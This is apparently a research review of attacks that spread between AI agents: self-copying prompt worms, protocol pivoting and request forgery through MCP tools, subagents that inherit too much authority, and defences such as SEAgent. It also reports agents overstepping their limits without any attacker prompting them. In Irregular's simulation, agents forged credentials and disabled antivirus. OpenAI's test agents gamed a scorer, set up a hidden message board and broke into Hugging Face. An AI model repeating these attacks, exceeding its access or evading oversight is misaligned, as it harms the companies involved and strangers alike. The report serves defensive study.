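The researchers tested the worm with Google's Gemini Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4 and LLaVA, an open model that can read images, and used it to send spam and steal data. The worm spread only if the search retrieved the malicious message, the model copied it into the reply, nobody removed the odd passage before the reply was sent, and the recipient used a similar assistant. Each user had only one agent, so the worm moved between people's mailboxes rather than within a team of agents.

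### Prompt Infection

Seven months later, Lee and Tiwari (2024) applied the idea within a single multi-agent system in *Prompt Infection*. In their simulated application, agents worked on each job in a fixed order. The first opened an email, a PDF or a web page, and the others, with roles such as summariser and editor, reworked the result. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Lee and Tiwari paired each of 120 user requests with three kinds of harm (a scam, false content and a link to malware), for 360 combinations. For a separate test of data theft, they gave one agent a file of invented personal details.

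The infectious text overrode the agent's own task, listed jobs for agents with particular tools, left a blank space for data, and told each agent to copy the whole text. In the data theft, the agent with access to the file filled in the blank, and a later agent wrote a program to send the data out. In the other attacks, the last agent did not copy the text and gave the user only the harmful answer, so the user never saw the instructions.

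Lee and Tiwari describe the effect as a collapse of the system's structure. Normally N agents turn a request x into

f_N(… f₂(f₁(x)) …)

where each f is a different job. Once the text has spread, every agent performs the same function, which takes the text and the data gathered so far and passes both on.

One experiment compared instructions that copied themselves from agent to agent with a simpler text that only told the first agent to give the second an order. When all the agents could see the whole conversation, the self-copying instructions succeeded more than three times as often with GPT-3.5, but only about 14 per cent more often with GPT-4o. In data thefts with more than three agents, they did slightly worse than the simpler text, probably because the agents had to reproduce a long passage while doing a complicated job.

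Self-copying made a much bigger difference when each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation. The simpler text then rarely got past two agents. The self-copying text could go further, but it succeeded about 20 per cent less often than with a shared history, because the chain broke if one agent failed to repeat it. With a shared history, the other agents can still read the instruction even if one ignores it.

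The attacks succeeded more often with GPT-4o than with the weaker GPT-3.5. Lee and Tiwari still conclude that GPT-4o is better at recognising an attack, because it ignored 66 per cent of the self-copying texts and GPT-3.5 only 9 per cent. But those percentages are probably shares of the failed attacks, not of all attempts, since they come from a breakdown of why attacks failed. If so, they don't show that GPT-4o resisted more often, only that when an attack failed, GPT-4o had usually ignored the text, whereas with GPT-3.5 there was more often another reason, such as incomplete copying. GPT-5.2 seems to have been protected by similar accidents in Malla and Siby's experiment.

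In a second experiment, Lee and Tiwari simulated a town of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked to one another in random pairs. One agent started with the infectious text in place of its normal instructions, so the experiment did not test whether an attacker could compromise that agent. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, selected partly by how important a model rated them on a scale of 1 to 10. The infectious text included an instruction to rate it 10. With that instruction, the text reached every agent in about five turns in a town of 10 and about eleven in a town of 50. Without the instruction, the text received an average rating of 1.94 and the infection died out after three turns.

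The paper describes the spread as more efficient in larger towns, because the number of turns it took grew more slowly than the population. Any infection should spread this way if each carrier can pass it to a new partner every turn, since the number of carriers can double each time. The more useful result is that the worm depended on a memory system that let a text influence its own rating.

Lee and Tiwari also tried labelling every message with the name of the agent that sent it. This alone cut the attacks' success rate by only 5 per cent, because a label identifies the sender but not where the sender got the text. When they also marked agents' text with a special symbol, none of the attacks worked. However, they had written those attacks by hand, and they warn that attacks generated by an algorithm might still succeed.

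Later work, including the two-agent test by Lupinacci and colleagues, confirms that planted instructions still pass from one agent to another, but it provides less evidence about long chains. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 routes of attack on a six-agent system meant to represent those in commercial use, and 31.2 per cent of the injections succeeded before the researchers added defences. That figure covers a range of attacks, so it does not estimate how far a self-copying text would spread with current models.

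### Protocol pivoting

The agents in Lee and Tiwari's application all belonged to one system. Companies also connect agents built by different suppliers through common standards, such as MCP and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), which carries tasks between agents. In October 2026 several news sites reported that Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, had found a way to exploit the connections between such standards. He calls it protocol pivoting. *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, on the French site Developpez.com, gives the fullest account.

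1. The attacker's text reaches a minor agent, such as one that translates documents or analyses data. Agents like this often have weak filters or none.
2. The agent forwards the text to another agent as ordinary work. It may have received its own task over MCP and pass this one on over A2A, and information about who authorised the task often gets lost in the change.
3. The second agent trusts colleagues inside the company, so it accepts an order that it might have refused from an outsider.
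4. It calls a tool, and the tool's server sends a request to an address that the attacker chose and could not have reached directly.

The instruction moves because an agent treats it as a task to pass on, not because it copies itself. The false error in the experiments on control-flow hijacking moved in much the same way. To spread the instruction further, an attacker would need each new agent to pass it on too.

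### Requests from inside the network

The fourth step is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send a request on the attacker's behalf. This helps the attacker because many internal services accept requests only from machines on the company's own network. AgentCore's metadata service is restricted in a similar way. A tool's server, like an agent, can be a confused deputy, because the attacker can use its position in the network.

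Mohiuddin's best-documented finding concerns Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects agents to databases and other sources. One of its components fetches data from a web service. The company running the toolbox sets the service's address, and a caller such as an agent can supply the path, the part after the site's name. The toolbox ran some checks on what the caller supplied, but it followed any redirect the service returned, meaning an instruction to look at another address. A carefully chosen path could trigger a redirect to an internal address.

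MITRE's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), the official record of the flaw, credits Mohiuddin with discovering it and rates its severity 8.0 out of 10. An attacker needed no account and no action by a user, and could seriously compromise the secrecy and integrity of data. Google assigned the score itself, and NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, has no separate assessment. According to Developpez.com, Google's fix restricts which network addresses the toolbox may contact and rejects an unsafe starting address at startup.

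The flaw Mohiuddin found at Rapid7, a security company, scored 2.7, and Rapid7 fixed it in September. The press accounts don't explain the low score. In general, the damage from a forged request depends on what the server can reach, whether the service at the other end requires a password, and whether the attacker sees the reply. An attacker gains little from learning only that an internal address exists, but a returned credential may give them access to a whole cloud account.

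INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65056* (2026) describes another tool, mcp-webresearch, which let an agent open web pages but did not block internal addresses. An attacker could use prompt injection to send its browser to a cloud metadata service, which would return credentials into the model's input. The flaw has a severity score of 8.3. SC Media's *Grafana fixes critical SSRF flaw affecting Grafana MCP servers* reports a similar flaw, scored 9.1, in the MCP server of Grafana, a monitoring product. Google's toolbox had a second flaw of this type, in a tool for healthcare data. It could also leak credentials, and OSV's *CVE-2026-16481* (2026) lists it at 8.4.

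Request forgery through agent tools is therefore well established, but the evidence that one agent passed the attack to another is much weaker. MITRE's record on the toolbox mentions a malicious prompt as one way to supply the path, but no second agent, and an attacker could have exploited the flaw just as easily through a single agent. Developpez.com says JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the US federal government have also acknowledged vulnerabilities related to MCP. It claims that in every case an attacker could make one agent pass malicious instructions to others. But it identifies no product, severity score or fix for any of these four, and at one point it counts five organisations after naming six.

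Infobae, a Spanish-language news site, explains the chain using an imaginary office with three specialised employees, but it adds no evidence about the four either. An acknowledged flaw could be anything from a working attack across several agents to a careless redirect in one tool. Until Mohiuddin or the organisations publish the details, his account is the only evidence for the common pattern.

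### A new name for prompt injection?

Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec, who has also studied attacks on MCP, disputes that protocol pivoting is a new class of attack. He considers it essentially a form of prompt injection, according to *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, an article on the Russian site iXBT.

The disagreement affects where a company looks for the fault. If Vervier is right, the company already knows the problem and should concentrate on what its agents can do after reading a stranger's text. Mohiuddin thinks each protocol protects its own entry point, but nobody checks what passes between them. If so, the handover would need a check that tells the receiving agent on whose behalf it is working. The maintainers of MCP and A2A would also have to work together, because neither group could solve the problem by changing only its own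 standard.

Vervier is right about how the attack starts, as Trail of Bits was about control-flow hijacking. But calling the whole chain prompt injection could lead a company to watch only its models' inputs. Meged told Help Net Security that in his own attacks on coding agents, injection "was just the delivery mechanism" and the real flaws lay in how the surrounding software decided what to trust.

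Neither name would have helped Google's engineers find the fault in the toolbox. They fixed it by controlling which addresses the software could contact, a fix for request forgery that is older than language models. According to an analysis quoted by Developpez.com, the fixes for such flaws haven't changed in 20 years, and developers should treat anything a model sends to a tool as input from a stranger on the internet. That would have protected the toolbox whether the malicious path came from one agent, five agents or a person. Mohiuddin's term is more useful for describing the loss of authorisation between agents, but that part of his findings has the least public evidence.

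### Spread outside research

There is no publicly confirmed case of a self-copying prompt spreading from agent to agent outside research. Lee and Tiwari kept their texts out of public systems. Mohiuddin's attacks were proofs of concept. The US agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the Google flaw in its 31 July assessment.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* cites a count of at least 21 documented attacks that passed through four or more of seven stages. The stages are phases of an attack rather than separate agents, and the documented attacks may include researchers' demonstrations. The count is evidence that injections have grown more elaborate, but it doesn't show that any of them has copied itself through a company's agents.

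Users might not notice a worm of this kind, because the last agent can leave the instruction out of its answer. The worm would be harder to hide from the company running the agents, because each handover before the last needs a nearly complete copy of the instruction. A company that keeps its agents' messages could search them for those copies.

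## Delegation that passes on too much authority

An agent that creates its own helpers can pass on its whole conversation and its permissions as a routine part of delegating work, whereas a worm spreads only if each agent repeats it. Two studies from 2026 examine how agents get too much authority from one another, rather than from a default role as on AgentCore.

### Actions the task did not need

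Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, define privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum that the user's request requires. Let q be the request and T_q the smallest set of actions that fulfils it. An agent escalates its privileges if it takes an action τ for which

τ ∉ T_q

Actions include tool calls and messages to other agents, along with their details. In the price comparison, opening the supplier's page belongs to T_q, but using the same tool to open another site does not.

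This definition is broader than identity escalation. If the code agent reads salary records during the price comparison, it gains no new permission, because its service account already had access. It still escalates under this definition, as do most hijacked agents. The definition would also count an agent's mistake as escalation, so Ji and colleagues assume that agents exceed the task only when an attacker prompts them. That assumption does not always hold, since the Replit agent deleted a database without an attacker prompting it.

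By going through every type of input and action in their model, they arrived at five routes of attack:

1. A malicious user gives the agent the instruction directly.
2. The instruction arrives in a tool's result, such as a web page.
3. The agent retrieves it from a document store that the attacker has tampered with.
4. One agent sends it to another, which acts as a confused deputy.
5. An untrusted agent that someone has installed misuses its own tools.

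### The search agent and the front door

The last two routes require several agents or an outside agent. Ji and colleagues demonstrated an attack that combines a malicious agent with a confused deputy. They used a version of AutoGen that runs on AIOS, software that treats agents like apps on an operating system.

1. The user installs a web browser app from a third party. It comes with a search agent whose standing instructions the user cannot see. They tell it to ask for the front door to be unlocked before every search.
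2. The user asks the agent to look something up.
3. The search agent broadcasts a message to all the other agents, asking for help unlocking the door.
4. The agent that controls the smart lock receives the message and calls its unlocking tool.

The search agent never had access to that tool. The attack also worked with an honest search agent that read a malicious instruction in a search result. Ji and colleagues report working versions on standard AutoGen and on a second AIOS system, but give no success rates.

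### Rules about where information has been

Their defence, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, in which software enforces central rules no matter what an agent decides. Each tool has five labels: what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, whether its output might contain hostile text, and whether that output is personal. Each agent has a label showing whether it comes from a verified source, and document stores have labels for trust and privacy.

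While the agents work, SEAgent draws a graph of how information moves between users, agents, tools and document stores. Before each tool call, it compares the graph with its rules. The tested set had four:

- After unfiltered content from outside, no agent may use a tool that writes or executes if its sensitivity is moderate or high.
- Highly sensitive personal data may not flow to the email tool.
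- Content from an unverified document store may not lead to any tool above low sensitivity.
- An unverified agent may not use such a tool, either directly or through another agent.

In the smart-lock case, SEAgent blocked the call to the unlocking tool even though the lock agent's model had accepted the request. It blocked the call because the browser's agent was unverified and the tool was highly sensitive.

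SEAgent uses fixed rules about risky flows instead of working out T_q, and these rules can also block legitimate work. If the company labelled its program-running tool as moderately sensitive, the first rule would block the price comparison, because text from the supplier's page leads to a program being run. Cutting the path between the browsing agent and the code agent has the same problem.

The rules may also miss long chains. In the matching procedure printed in the paper, SEAgent compares a rule only with paths of the same length, and a wildcard takes up one place in the path. If the software follows this procedure literally, the fourth rule would miss a request that passed through two intermediate agents. The paper says elsewhere that wildcards cover indirect paths, so the software may be more flexible.

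### What SEAgent blocked and what it cost

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on two standard collections of attacks on single agents. Without protection, attacks succeeded between 7 and 80 per cent of the time on InjecAgent, depending on the category, and 39 per cent of the time overall on AgentDojo. With SEAgent, the success rate was zero on both. On InjecAgent, SEAgent's rules blocked actions about as often as attacks had succeeded without them, so the attacks still led the model to attempt the harmful step, but the rules prevented it.

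This result depends on correct labels. A model proposed the labels, and human reviewers corrected its mistakes. The model and the reviewers agreed least often about sensitivity. For example, the model rated a tool for opening web pages as low sensitivity, while the reviewers rated it moderate. With the model's label, none of the sensitivity rules would have stopped that tool.

The rules also suit the tests rather well. In InjecAgent's data-theft tests, the stolen data always leaves through Gmail, and one of the four rules is about email. Under the paper's criteria, fetching something from the web counts as reading, so an agent that leaked data inside a web address would probably get past both the email rule and the rule on outside content.

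When each ordinary task arrived as a single request, SEAgent wrongly blocked only two, both because an agent had consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it. In a second test, which used SEAgent's own memory component to carry information between turns, the share of correct tool calls fell from 73 to 68 per cent overall. They call this drop modest, but on tasks that needed two tools the share fell from 74 to 50 per cent.

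There is much less evidence for multi-agent systems. The researchers tested SEAgent against only one multi-agent attack, the smart-lock case. They also ran 60 ordinary travel and mortgage tasks with teams of nine and five agents. The teams completed slightly more travel tasks and noticeably more mortgage tasks with SEAgent than without it, but the researchers enforced no rules because the tools were simulated and had no labels. Those results therefore measure the memory component and cannot show how often the rules would interrupt legitimate work between agents.

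### What a new subagent receives

SEAgent checks what agents do with their tools. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, look at an earlier moment, when a parent agent creates a child. They tested three open-source frameworks, OpenClaw, Hermes and Agent Zero, and concentrated on OpenClaw, a popular personal agent. A new OpenClaw child could receive four things:

- **Context:** files with general instructions and descriptions of tools.
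- **Memory:** the parent's chat history, including anything an attacker had planted there.
- **Tools:** everything except the tools for managing sessions, so the child could run commands, change files and browse the web.
- **Permissions:** the parent's saved logins, as a fallback if the child had none of its own.

Whether an OpenClaw child agent receives a full copy of its parent's memory depends on the type of child, although the paper describes full copying as general behaviour. According to one version of OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* documentation page, children start with a clean transcript by default, but those attached to a chat thread, where a user can keep talking to them, start with a copy of the parent's conversation. The finding is therefore strongest for these longer-lived children, which Cai and colleagues used in their memory test.

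They require a secure framework to preserve three properties. A child may see only the memory its parent meant to share. Only an agent's parent or the main agent may stop it. And a child b with the role ρ(b) may use only the tools its role needs, written τ(ρ(b)):

Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b))

A fourth problem is that if the parent corrects or deletes part of its own memory after the child has started, the child keeps the old copy.

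### Demonstrated and deduced

Cai and colleagues ran one demonstration for each problem on OpenClaw. In the memory test, they told the main agent to open a certain file whenever someone mentioned popcorn. They then created a child agent to tell jokes about history. When they mentioned popcorn to the child, it opened the file, although nobody had given it that rule.

| Problem | Demonstrated on OpenClaw | Deduced from the model |
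|---|---|---|
| Memory | A child followed a rule given only to its parent | One planted instruction can reach every descendant |
| Tools | A child ran a disguised program and set it to start at every login | A hijacked child can misuse any tool the framework exposes |
| Outdated copies | The main agent recorded a file as safe while a child changed it | A planted instruction survives in children after the parent deletes it |
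| Stopping agents | A child stopped another child's work when asked | A hijacked child could shut down an agent that monitors it |

The deductions hold only if the model's assumptions do. An instruction reaches every descendant's memory only if each parent copies everything, and each agent must still obey it. The file demonstration is weaker evidence than it looks because it does not test whether a deleted instruction survives in a child agent. It shows two agents disagreeing about a shared file, which is a familiar problem in ordinary software.

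The researchers worked in isolated containers, gave the agents' instructions themselves, and had switched on command-line access, which they describe as a change from the default. They assume that the attacker has already compromised one agent. They harmed nobody and reported the problems to the frameworks' maintainers before publishing, but the paper includes no replies.

All four problems also appeared with five other models, including GPT-5.2-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2, although the paper does not report how many attempts each took. Cai and colleagues conclude that the framework is at fault and that changing the model would not help. This is convincing for excess tools, because a model cannot use a tool the framework withholds, but less convincing for the other child's termination, since a more cautious model might have refused.

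Hermes and Agent Zero create child agents only for single tasks, and parents pass on less of their memory. Neither framework limits a child's tools to its role, though Hermes asks the user to confirm some critical commands. The paper reports no equivalent demonstrations on these two frameworks, so its conclusions about them are based mainly on their design. Cai and colleagues say the two are less exposed because they lack features that future versions might add.

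### Limits that children failed to inherit

OpenClaw's security advisory *GHSA-4w7m-58cg-cmff* (OSV, 2026) describes a flaw that let a restricted subagent stop another subagent of the same parent or give it new instructions. The other subagent would then use its broader tools on the restricted one's behalf, which is identity escalation through a confused deputy. The flaw had a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, and OpenClaw fixed it in release 2026.3.11.

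Cai and colleagues tested "Version 3.13". If that means release 2026.3.13, one child could still stop another after the fix. They do not explain how the child did this, and with command-line access it may have used a different route.

In two other flaws, by contrast, the child agent inherited too few restrictions. GitLab's *GHSA-p7gr-f84w-hqg5* (2026) reports that an agent inside a sandbox could create a child outside it. GitLab's *GHSA-474h-prjg-mmw3* (2026), published a day later, describes the same problem in a different method of starting agents. A compromised agent could have escaped its own limits by delegating work to such a child.

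A child agent should therefore inherit all of its parent's restrictions but only the permissions it needs. OpenClaw now partly follows this rule. According to a later version of OpenClaw's *Sub-agents*, children that appear to the user as ordinary sessions are exempt from the built-in limits on subagents' tools, but they keep the parent's sandbox and any limits the owner has set.

### Copying permissions or granting what is needed

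Suppose the company redesigns the printer-paper system so that the orchestrator creates the browsing agent and the code agent for each request. The orchestrator must then hold every permission it might need to give them.

| Permission | Orchestrator (parent) | Needed by the browsing agent | Needed by the code agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open web pages | Any site | The supplier's price page | None |
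| Read files with the employee's token | All her files | The folder of purchase records | None |
| Run programs | Yes | No | Yes, without network access |
| Read databases through the service account | Several departments | None | None |
| Create and stop agents | Yes | No | No |
| See the conversation | All of it | The web address and folder name | The figures to compare |

If the orchestrator copies its permissions to both child agents, each gets everything in the orchestrator's column. An instruction hidden on the supplier's page could then make the browsing agent run the attacker's program and read the databases itself. The attacker would no longer need to get the instruction past the orchestrator to the code agent, so dividing the work between agents would give no protection.

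With P for a set of permissions and N for those the subtask needs, the two approaches are

copying: P_child = P_parent
narrowing: P_child = P_parent ∩ N

Under the second, neither child gets the service account, because the code agent only has to subtract figures it already has. *L3M* (2026), a design for running agents, rejects any request to give a child more authority than its parent has. This limit is useful, but it still allows a parent to pass on all of its own authority. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends narrowing authority at every handover and checking it again before each privileged action.

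Cai and colleagues propose a registry that would fix each child agent's tools when the parent creates it, but they did not measure how well it works. The registry would grant tools by role, so if the company gave code agents access to the databases for other jobs, this agent would get access too.

Even the narrow grant leaves a risk, because the browsing agent has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta: the private purchase records, the supplier's text and a connection to the supplier's server. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) points out that the danger comes from the combination of access an agent holds, not from any single call. The company could avoid this risk by creating one agent for the page and another for the folder.

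### Turning a request into permissions

The table was easy to fill in because the task was simple and its steps were already known. Usually only the request is known in advance. Ji and colleagues call T_q "oracle-defined", meaning that someone is assumed to know the right set of actions already. Cai and colleagues similarly assume that someone has listed the tools each role needs.

In conventional software, a developer or administrator can write such a list. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that with an agent there may be only a user who types a task and knows little about security. The employee asked for a comparison with the supplier's current price list, but she did not say whether the agents may follow a link to another site to find it, or open a second folder to check for refunds. A strict grant could leave the task unfinished, while a generous one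 could give an attacker more access to exploit.

An agent sometimes needs details that appear only in text an attacker might control. Ji and colleagues show this with CaMeL, a defence that plans tool calls from the user's request before reading outside text. In their example, a homeowner asks the agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. The plan is correct, but an attacker adds a different ID to the message and gets the access instead. The agent could not have determined the permitted ID from the request alone.

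If a system derives the code agent's permissions from the task the orchestrator delegates, an attacker who injects a task also determines the permissions for it. It is safer to derive them from the employee's original request, but the employee may not have mentioned programs or databases.

A model could translate the request into access rules, but even explicit policies are hard to translate. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested this on 372 written policies. Direct prompting produced correct executable rules for 15.3 per cent of them, and a more careful procedure did so for 50.3 per cent. An employee's request is likely to be harder to translate, since it describes a result rather than who may do what. Small mistakes can also matter. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the example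 of a rule meant to cover names beginning "project-data/" that covers every name beginning "project-".

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this translation one of the field's hardest problems and lists three approaches, none with formal guarantees. The system could show the user the proposed permissions, use templates approved in advance for common tasks, or give everyday requests a precise formal meaning. A template would suit a monthly price comparison, but not a task nobody had anticipated. Asking the user is more flexible but, like ServiceNow's supervised mode, depends on the user's attention. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission requests, though many of those requests may have been legitimate.

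They propose letting permissions change during the task. In their example, a coding assistant has to summarise the open issues in one repository. It needs two read-only tools, but a common type of GitHub token gives it about 40, of which 16 can make changes. The next task might be to repair the code, which requires write access. The agent would start with few permissions and borrow more for a limited time. Each extra permission would use up part of a budget, and separate software would enforce the limits and refuse dangerous combinations. Nobody has tested whether this works. The agent's owner would still have to set the outer limits, but could do so once for each agent instead of for every request.

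## Break-ins by agents that no attacker had hijacked

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face, although no attacker had prompted them and their instructions did not permit it. The incident was a large-scale counterexample to Ji and colleagues' assumption that agents exceed their task only under attack.

Suppose nobody has planted any text in the printer-paper system, but the company has withdrawn the employee's access to the purchase records. The browsing agent accurately reports that it cannot open the folder. The orchestrator looks for another way to finish the job and uses the code agent, whose service account can read the purchasing database. The employee gets her comparison, based on figures the company had decided she should not see.

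An agent can break in this way only if it meets an obstacle, has a tool or credential that can get around it, and treats gaining access as part of the task. Triedman and colleagues created the obstacle with a false error message, but real faults and access rules often create the same kind of obstacle.

### Irregular's simulated company

In March 2026 the AI security firm Irregular published *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, a study of whether agents would attack a company's systems without anyone asking them to. The agents did routine work for a simulated company called MegaCorp, such as researching documents, helping with writing and maintaining backup archives.

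According to the Irish Examiner's *'Exploit every vulnerability'*, the agents used publicly available models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and X. Some forged credentials, which is identity escalation. Others overrode anti-virus software to download files they knew contained malware, and some pressured other agents to get round safety checks. The news item *AI Agents Leaked Passwords and Disabled Antivirus Without Being Asked To* adds that agents published passwords when asked to draft LinkedIn posts from internal documents.

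The same item quotes an instruction telling the agents to "creatively work around any obstacles", which makes it harder to say that they decided to attack by themselves. The instruction doesn't distinguish a broken link from an access rule, and an agent that takes it literally will try to get past both. A human employee would probably understand that the instruction didn't cover forging credentials. An agent that gives up at the first error is of little use, so developers have a good reason to write such instructions, and the setup is realistic in that respect.

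Measuring how much the instruction contributed would require running the same tasks with and without it. Two earlier cases suggest that it may not be the whole explanation. According to Irregular, one agent took root privileges, which give full control of a machine, without asking. Another model took authentication tokens from its environment, including one it had identified as another user's. Both were doing routine work, but two cases are too few to show how common this behavior is.

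Generous access also contributes to these break-ins. A prompt can make an agent look for a way round an obstacle, but the agent succeeds only if it can reach a working credential or tool. Irregular's co-founder Dan Lahav calls AI "a new form of insider risk". His firm benefits from that view, but the comparison is fair in one respect, because an agent, like an employee, already has some legitimate access before the break-in.

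Irregular describes its network as a proof of concept, so its results show what agents can do, not how often they do it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the research organisation METR, includes 25 other cases that combine deception with overreach, meaning that an agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. The agents in these cases did not effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence.

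### An impossible task at OpenAI

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for companies and researchers. The agents that broke into it were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and has to use it to retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves the agent got in. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of these agents in sandboxes, with its usual filters on dangerous cyber activity switched off to measure the models' full ability.

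The instructions allowed agents to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail, so the prompt explains less of the agents' behavior here than in Irregular's study. Training may explain more, because the internal research model behind most of the attack had been trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

Many agents also had a task they could not complete. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI's *Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) says that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

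OpenAI did not intend the agents to have any contact with one another. But they could all install software from the same internal package service, and some discovered that they could leave messages there. In Triedman and colleagues' graph, the shared service would connect all of these agents.

The behaviour had begun in training two months earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents that lack files for their tasks probe the package service and start leaving notes there |
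| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service; around this time an internal team notices |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the service |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the test and the message board; they advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Agents' heavy use brings the service down; OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the messages, and resumes testing |
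| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shares them |
| 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19–20 July | An alert about other activity leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the break-in |
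| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' part |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals. The June alert is the clearest example, because the staff who investigated it had already identified the test and the improvised message board.

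### How the agents organised themselves

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack used the internal research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

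The board began when one agent asked for help after concluding that its task was impossible. Within hours, more than 50 other agents were posting. A second agent with the same task and a much larger budget took over the first one's notes and began assigning work to others. METR estimates that this second agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

The agents also developed rules for working together, such as announcing risky steps so that others could veto them. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. Sotiropoulos recommends such signing as a defence, but here it made unauthorised cooperation more reliable.

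Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the others. One experiment required an agent to disable its own target program, and so almost certainly fail its task, to see whether a modified copy would replace it. Other agents recruited agents with little budget left and, when those agents hesitated, pressed them to keep their promises.

### Where the agents gained authority and ran code

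The agents gained authority and ran code on several systems, two of which belonged to OpenAI.

| System | Authority gained | Code run |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package service | Administrator rights, in June and again in July | The agents' own extensions, and later other commands |
| A sandbox that another organisation rented from the cloud company Modal | Full control inside the sandbox | Programs that relayed requests to Hugging Face and other services |
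| Hugging Face | Users' exposed credentials, then the company's own | Commands on 41 workers, which process users' datasets |
| OpenAI's research infrastructure, 19 July | Administrator rights over a group of machines | Programs outside the agents' container |

Modal says its own platform remained secure. The events of 19 July played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but they set off the alert that led OpenAI to discover its agents' involvement.

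At Hugging Face, the users' credentials let the agents upload datasets but not control any servers. One agent then uploaded a malicious dataset, and Hugging Face's software disclosed some of the company's own credentials while processing it. The software was a confused deputy, since it used its access to internal files on behalf of whoever supplied the dataset. Later that day, another agent got a worker to run commands.

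From there, the agents needed less than 13 hours to gain administrative access across several groups of Hugging Face's machines. They downloaded four private code repositories and parts of some private datasets. They also proposed a change to a private repository, but nobody merged it. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

Unlike the demonstrations on ServiceNow and AgentCore, this was a real intrusion into a company that had not agreed to any test. Hugging Face lost control of private data and credentials, even if the agent "wasn't trying to break things", as an employee who worked on the company's investigation told Fortune (2026).

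### What the agents were looking for

METR and OpenAI describe the motive somewhat differently. OpenAI presents the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding or stealing solutions. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag. They looked for ways to make a false solution look genuine, and hoped to learn more about the scorer from data at Hugging Face. According to METR, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have cheated without the attack by submitting the flags they had calculated.

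METR had a model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it labelled about 60 per cent as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 per cent as mainly interested in solutions or records. METR did not check these classifications in detail and says the two motives were often hard to separate. The figures support METR's interpretation, but not strongly enough to rule out OpenAI's. If METR is right, keeping the answers out of reach would not have been enough to prevent the attack.

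The agents often recognised that they were going too far. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another identified the uploads as malicious and did not take part. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined it.

METR's account has limits. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although agents using that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. About 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained tool results that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. OpenAI set the dates the investigation could cover and could remove confidential material, though METR says the report notes every important removal. The account of May and most of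 June comes from OpenAI alone.

### Ten runs out of 122

METR says only that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so we can't calculate the exact share that joined the attack. A smaller test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, does provide a rate. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes 122 runs of a cyber challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, or about 8 per cent, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, and AISI counted 19 such actions.

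The overall rate combines very different rates for individual models. AISI gives the number of actions for each model and says that GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
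| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

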